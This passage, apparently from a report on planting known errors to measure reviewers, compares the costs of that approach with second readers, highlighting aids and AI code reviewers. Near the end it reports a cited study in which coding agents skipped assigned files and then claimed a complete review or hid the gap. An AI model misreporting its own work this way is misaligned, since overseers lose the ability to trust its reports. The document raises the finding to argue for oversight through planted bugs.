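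Reviewers may also start hunting for planted errors instead of reviewing the work. Someone who has learned that the organiser usually alters a number may check every number and skim the argument. They will then catch more of the planted errors, even if they catch fewer of the natural ones. The control-room experiments make this plausible, because students who had experienced missed alarms checked more for missed alarms but no more for wrong diagnoses.

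To tell whether reviewers have become more careful or have only learned which errors to expect, the organiser can plant several kinds of error but give feedback on only some. Suppose reviewers get feedback on altered numbers but never on missing caveats. If after three months they catch more of both without raising more false alarms, they have probably become more careful. If they improve only on altered numbers, they have learned to look for the kind of error they get feedback on.

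## What planting costs and what else the time could buy

There is little evidence that planting errors keeps reviewers alert, so an organisation may get little more than a measurement of their performance. It could instead spend the time on a second reader, or buy an AI reviewer.

### What the costs depend on

Some costs grow with the number of planted errors:

- making each error and confirming that it is real
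- reviewing the item that contains it
- removing the error and any copies
- debriefing the reviewer

Planting an error takes about the same amount of reviewing time whether the organiser adds an extra item to the queue or alters a genuine one, because someone has to review the altered item again after the organiser restores it.

Reviewers who expect a test may also read everything more slowly and reject more sound items, and the time lost grows with the amount of ordinary work. In a busy team, this can take more time than the planted errors themselves, even if only a few are planted.

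The damage from a planted error that escapes is harder to budget for, because one accident can cost more than the rest of the programme. In April 2006 an X-ray machine at Atlanta's airport showed a screener a test image that looked like an explosive. According to AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown*, she pressed a button that should have identified it as a test, but nothing happened. Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) describes how staff searched the bags on the belt and couldn't find the device. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights ran at least 90 minutes late.

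The screener had caught the test item, so a block that stops only missed errors wouldn't have helped. The organiser also needs a quick way to tell reviewers that an error they caught was a test, and a backup for when the software fails.

### A worked budget

Suppose, as an illustration, that a team does 1,000 reviews a week at 10 minutes each, or 10,000 minutes in all. The organiser adds 20 items with planted errors. Each takes 30 minutes to make and check, and 10 minutes to review:

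20 × (30 + 10) = 800 minutes

Planting errors takes 8% of review time, and three-quarters of that is spent making the errors. If an AI model drafted them and an expert needed only 10 minutes to check each one, the total would fall from 800 minutes to 400. Removing the errors and debriefing people would add 100 minutes, at five minutes per error.

A small slowdown in reading matters more. If everyone reads the ordinary work 5% more slowly, the team loses another 500 minutes. By comparison, a second reader who checks 10% of the items takes 1,000 minutes.

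| | Minutes a week | Share of review time |
|---|---|---|
| Make and review 20 planted errors | 800 | 8% |
| The same, if all other reading slows by 5% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Second reader on 10% of items | 1,000 | 10% |

False alarms could add to this. If the false-alarm rate rises by one percentage point, reviewers wrongly reject about ten more items a week. At 20 minutes each, settling them takes another 200 minutes.

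### Whether planting slows people down

In one image-labelling experiment, people worked faster with known-answer items than without them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports the experiment, in which workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. For one group, about one photograph in five had a known answer, and workers saw their mistakes on those photographs as soon as they submitted their boxes. This group averaged 168.4 seconds per photograph, compared with 182.6 seconds for a group without known-answer photographs, and its boxes were slightly more accurate.

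The organiser shouldn't count on an 8% gain in speed, although it would save the team in the example nearly 800 minutes a week, enough to offset the time spent planting errors. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in time, and the two groups contained different people. Many workers left early when they met known-answer items, so those who stayed may have been quicker to begin with. The immediate feedback also taught them the task, which a covert test wouldn't do.

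Labelling faces is also very different from checking a program or a medical message. The experiments by Biro, Dratsch, Dissanayake and their colleagues can't supply the missing evidence, because each gave all its participants the same number of errors. An organisation that introduces planted errors to half its teams first can also compare how long the two halves take to review ordinary items.

### What a second reader finds

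Unlike planting errors, having a second reader check approved items can directly find natural errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items reviewed each week contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of them, missing 20. A random tenth of the approved items would contain about two of those. A second reader who also catches 60% would find about 1.2 a week, or fewer if both readers tend to miss the same errors.

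Second reading therefore takes 1,000 minutes a week and corrects about one error. Planting takes 800 minutes and corrects none, but it gives the organiser 20 results a week on how well the team checks. Second reading would take months to produce as much evidence about the catch rate, because so few items contain an error.

Planting could match the second reader if it made people more careful. The team would have to raise its catch rate from 60% to 62.4% to catch 1.2 more errors a week. Planting might well achieve this small improvement, but the organiser would need more than 6,000 planted errors in each period to detect it.

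A second reader is far more useful when given the riskiest items. If the riskiest tenth of the work contains half of the missed errors, a second reader would find about six of them a week in the same 1,000 minutes. An organisation that already knows its review is weak should probably spend its time on this second reading. Planting errors makes more sense when nobody knows whether reviewers catch 30% of errors or 90%.

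### Pointing reviewers to possible errors

Another option is to mark the passages that need checking. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. In the experiment, 140 of the firm's research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*).

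The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group received plain drafts. Another received drafts with orange highlights on statements that might be false and, below the text, a blue list of material the draft should have included. The third received the same marks plus purple highlights on text that was probably correct.

People with plain drafts missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people whose drafts had possible errors marked. Those with plain drafts noticed 17% of the omissions. Even people given a list of the missing material noticed only about half, 54% in the group with orange and blue marks and 48% in the group with all three colours.

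The group with all three colours took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second. The group with only orange and blue marks showed no statistically significant increase in time. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't give the size of that difference, and with fewer than 50 people per group, a moderate slowdown could have gone undetected. Marking text that was probably correct seems to have slowed reviewers considerably for no benefit.

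The researchers call these marks "beneficial friction", meaning an obstacle that makes people stop and think. Unlike planted errors, the highlights show people where to look. The experiment also included some planted errors without highlights, but only to measure what people noticed. The article doesn't report those results separately, so we can't tell whether people became less careful with unmarked text, as the mammography readers seemed to.

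The marks were also better than a working tool might produce. People had helped make them, and the reported times don't include that work.

### What an AI reviewer adds

An AI reviewer can read every item. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI agents on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change became part of the program, and people found the rest afterwards.

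The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. It found 64.2% of those that had got past human review. Combining its findings with the human reviewers' gives 82.1%:

50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

The researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after, so the 50% doesn't measure how often people catch bugs. The combined figure also holds only if someone reads the agent's comments and acts on every correct one. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

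Each review by the best agent cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average. A thousand reviews a week would cost about $3,000, though changes that a person can review in 10 minutes may be smaller than those in the test and cheaper to review. A smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found 78% as many bugs at 21% of the cost.

The larger burden may be the time people spend checking an agent's comments. The best agent wrote about six comments per change. If each took a minute to check, 1,000 reviews would create more than 6,000 minutes of work, nearly eight times as long as the planting budget allows. The added work could be less than that, because some of the checking would replace reading that people do now, and an agent may write fewer comments on sound changes, which the test didn't include.

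Changing the prompt can improve bug detection as much as paying for more agents. Combining five reviews by the same OpenAI model raised its detection rate by 4.7 percentage points at about five and a half times the cost. Asking that model for more comprehensive comments raised it by 5.3 points at a similar cost. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the same request, so an organisation should test such changes on the model it uses.

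### The case for ending human code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most code changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility. Another agent would check the rest and call in a person when it was uncertain.

Monperrus's argument has three parts. The first is that agents can already find defects, enforce style and explain code to colleagues more cheaply than people can. The second is that requiring a person to check AI-written code gives false assurance, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes too much effort. The third is that human review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. Monperrus, citing a study at Google, says developers spend an estimated 10% to 15% of their hours on review.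 If so, the time set aside for planting in the example would be about 1% of their working time.

The claim about false assurance is plausible because reviewers miss many errors, but that doesn't show that agents miss fewer. The paper presents no new experiment. Its main evidence of rapid progress is SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems, not whether they can find unreported ones.

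Yang and colleagues measured something closer to real review. In its first five comments, the best agent they tested missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Agents did much worse on two large private code collections, where more of the bugs took knowledge of the wider project to find. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. The researchers conclude that review without people is justified only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

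Open-source projects have moved towards more human review of AI-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the accepted changes written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent to write the code. Agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

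If agents do take over review, someone still has to measure how well they do it. Monperrus would guard against missed defects by requiring several agents to agree and to report how confident they are. An organisation needs cases with known answers to check whether an agent that reports 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten. Several agents can also agree because they all miss the same defect.

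An agent's own account of its review isn't enough to show that it reviewed every file. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Planting a bug in each file would quickly reveal such omissions.

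Measurement can also reduce human work by helping people choose between AI systems. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which two systems had nearly the same accuracy, but to reach a reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 items a week and 10 minutes per review, choosing the second system would save 960 minutes a week, more than the whole planting budget.

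Yang and colleagues recommend that teams regularly re-evaluate their agents on past bugs from their own code. These are natural errors, so they avoid the problem of transfer. But half the bugs in Yang and colleagues' open-source benchmark came from human reviewers' comments, and that source would disappear if people stopped reviewing. Planted errors could make up for some of that loss, and could include kinds that nobody has caught yet.

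### When to shrink or stop a programme

Before planting errors, the organiser should write down which results would lead to a change, such as adding a second reader or slowing the flow of work. If no result would lead to a change, the team should spend the time on second reading instead.

The team in the example would have 160 results after eight weeks, enough to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within about eight percentage points. The organiser could then cut planted errors from 20 a week to five. This would reduce the time required from 800 minutes to 200 and still give 65 results a quarter, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The organiser should return to 20 a week when the AI system or the type of work changes, or when the quarterly catch rate falls by more than that margin.

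The face-labelling experiment tested a similar schedule. Known-answer photographs were frequent at first and then dropped to one in 20, so a worker saw 11 in the first 100 instead of 20. Accuracy held steady as the work went on. In a later version, a worker who failed one of these photographs immediately got another, so the extra testing went to the people who seemed to need it.

The programme should stop at once if a planted error gets past the block, and resume only when the organiser has fixed the cause. It should end if nobody uses the results for two quarters. It should also end if slower reading and false alarms take up more time than a second reader would, unless experts who reread approved work find that reviewers are missing fewer natural errors.
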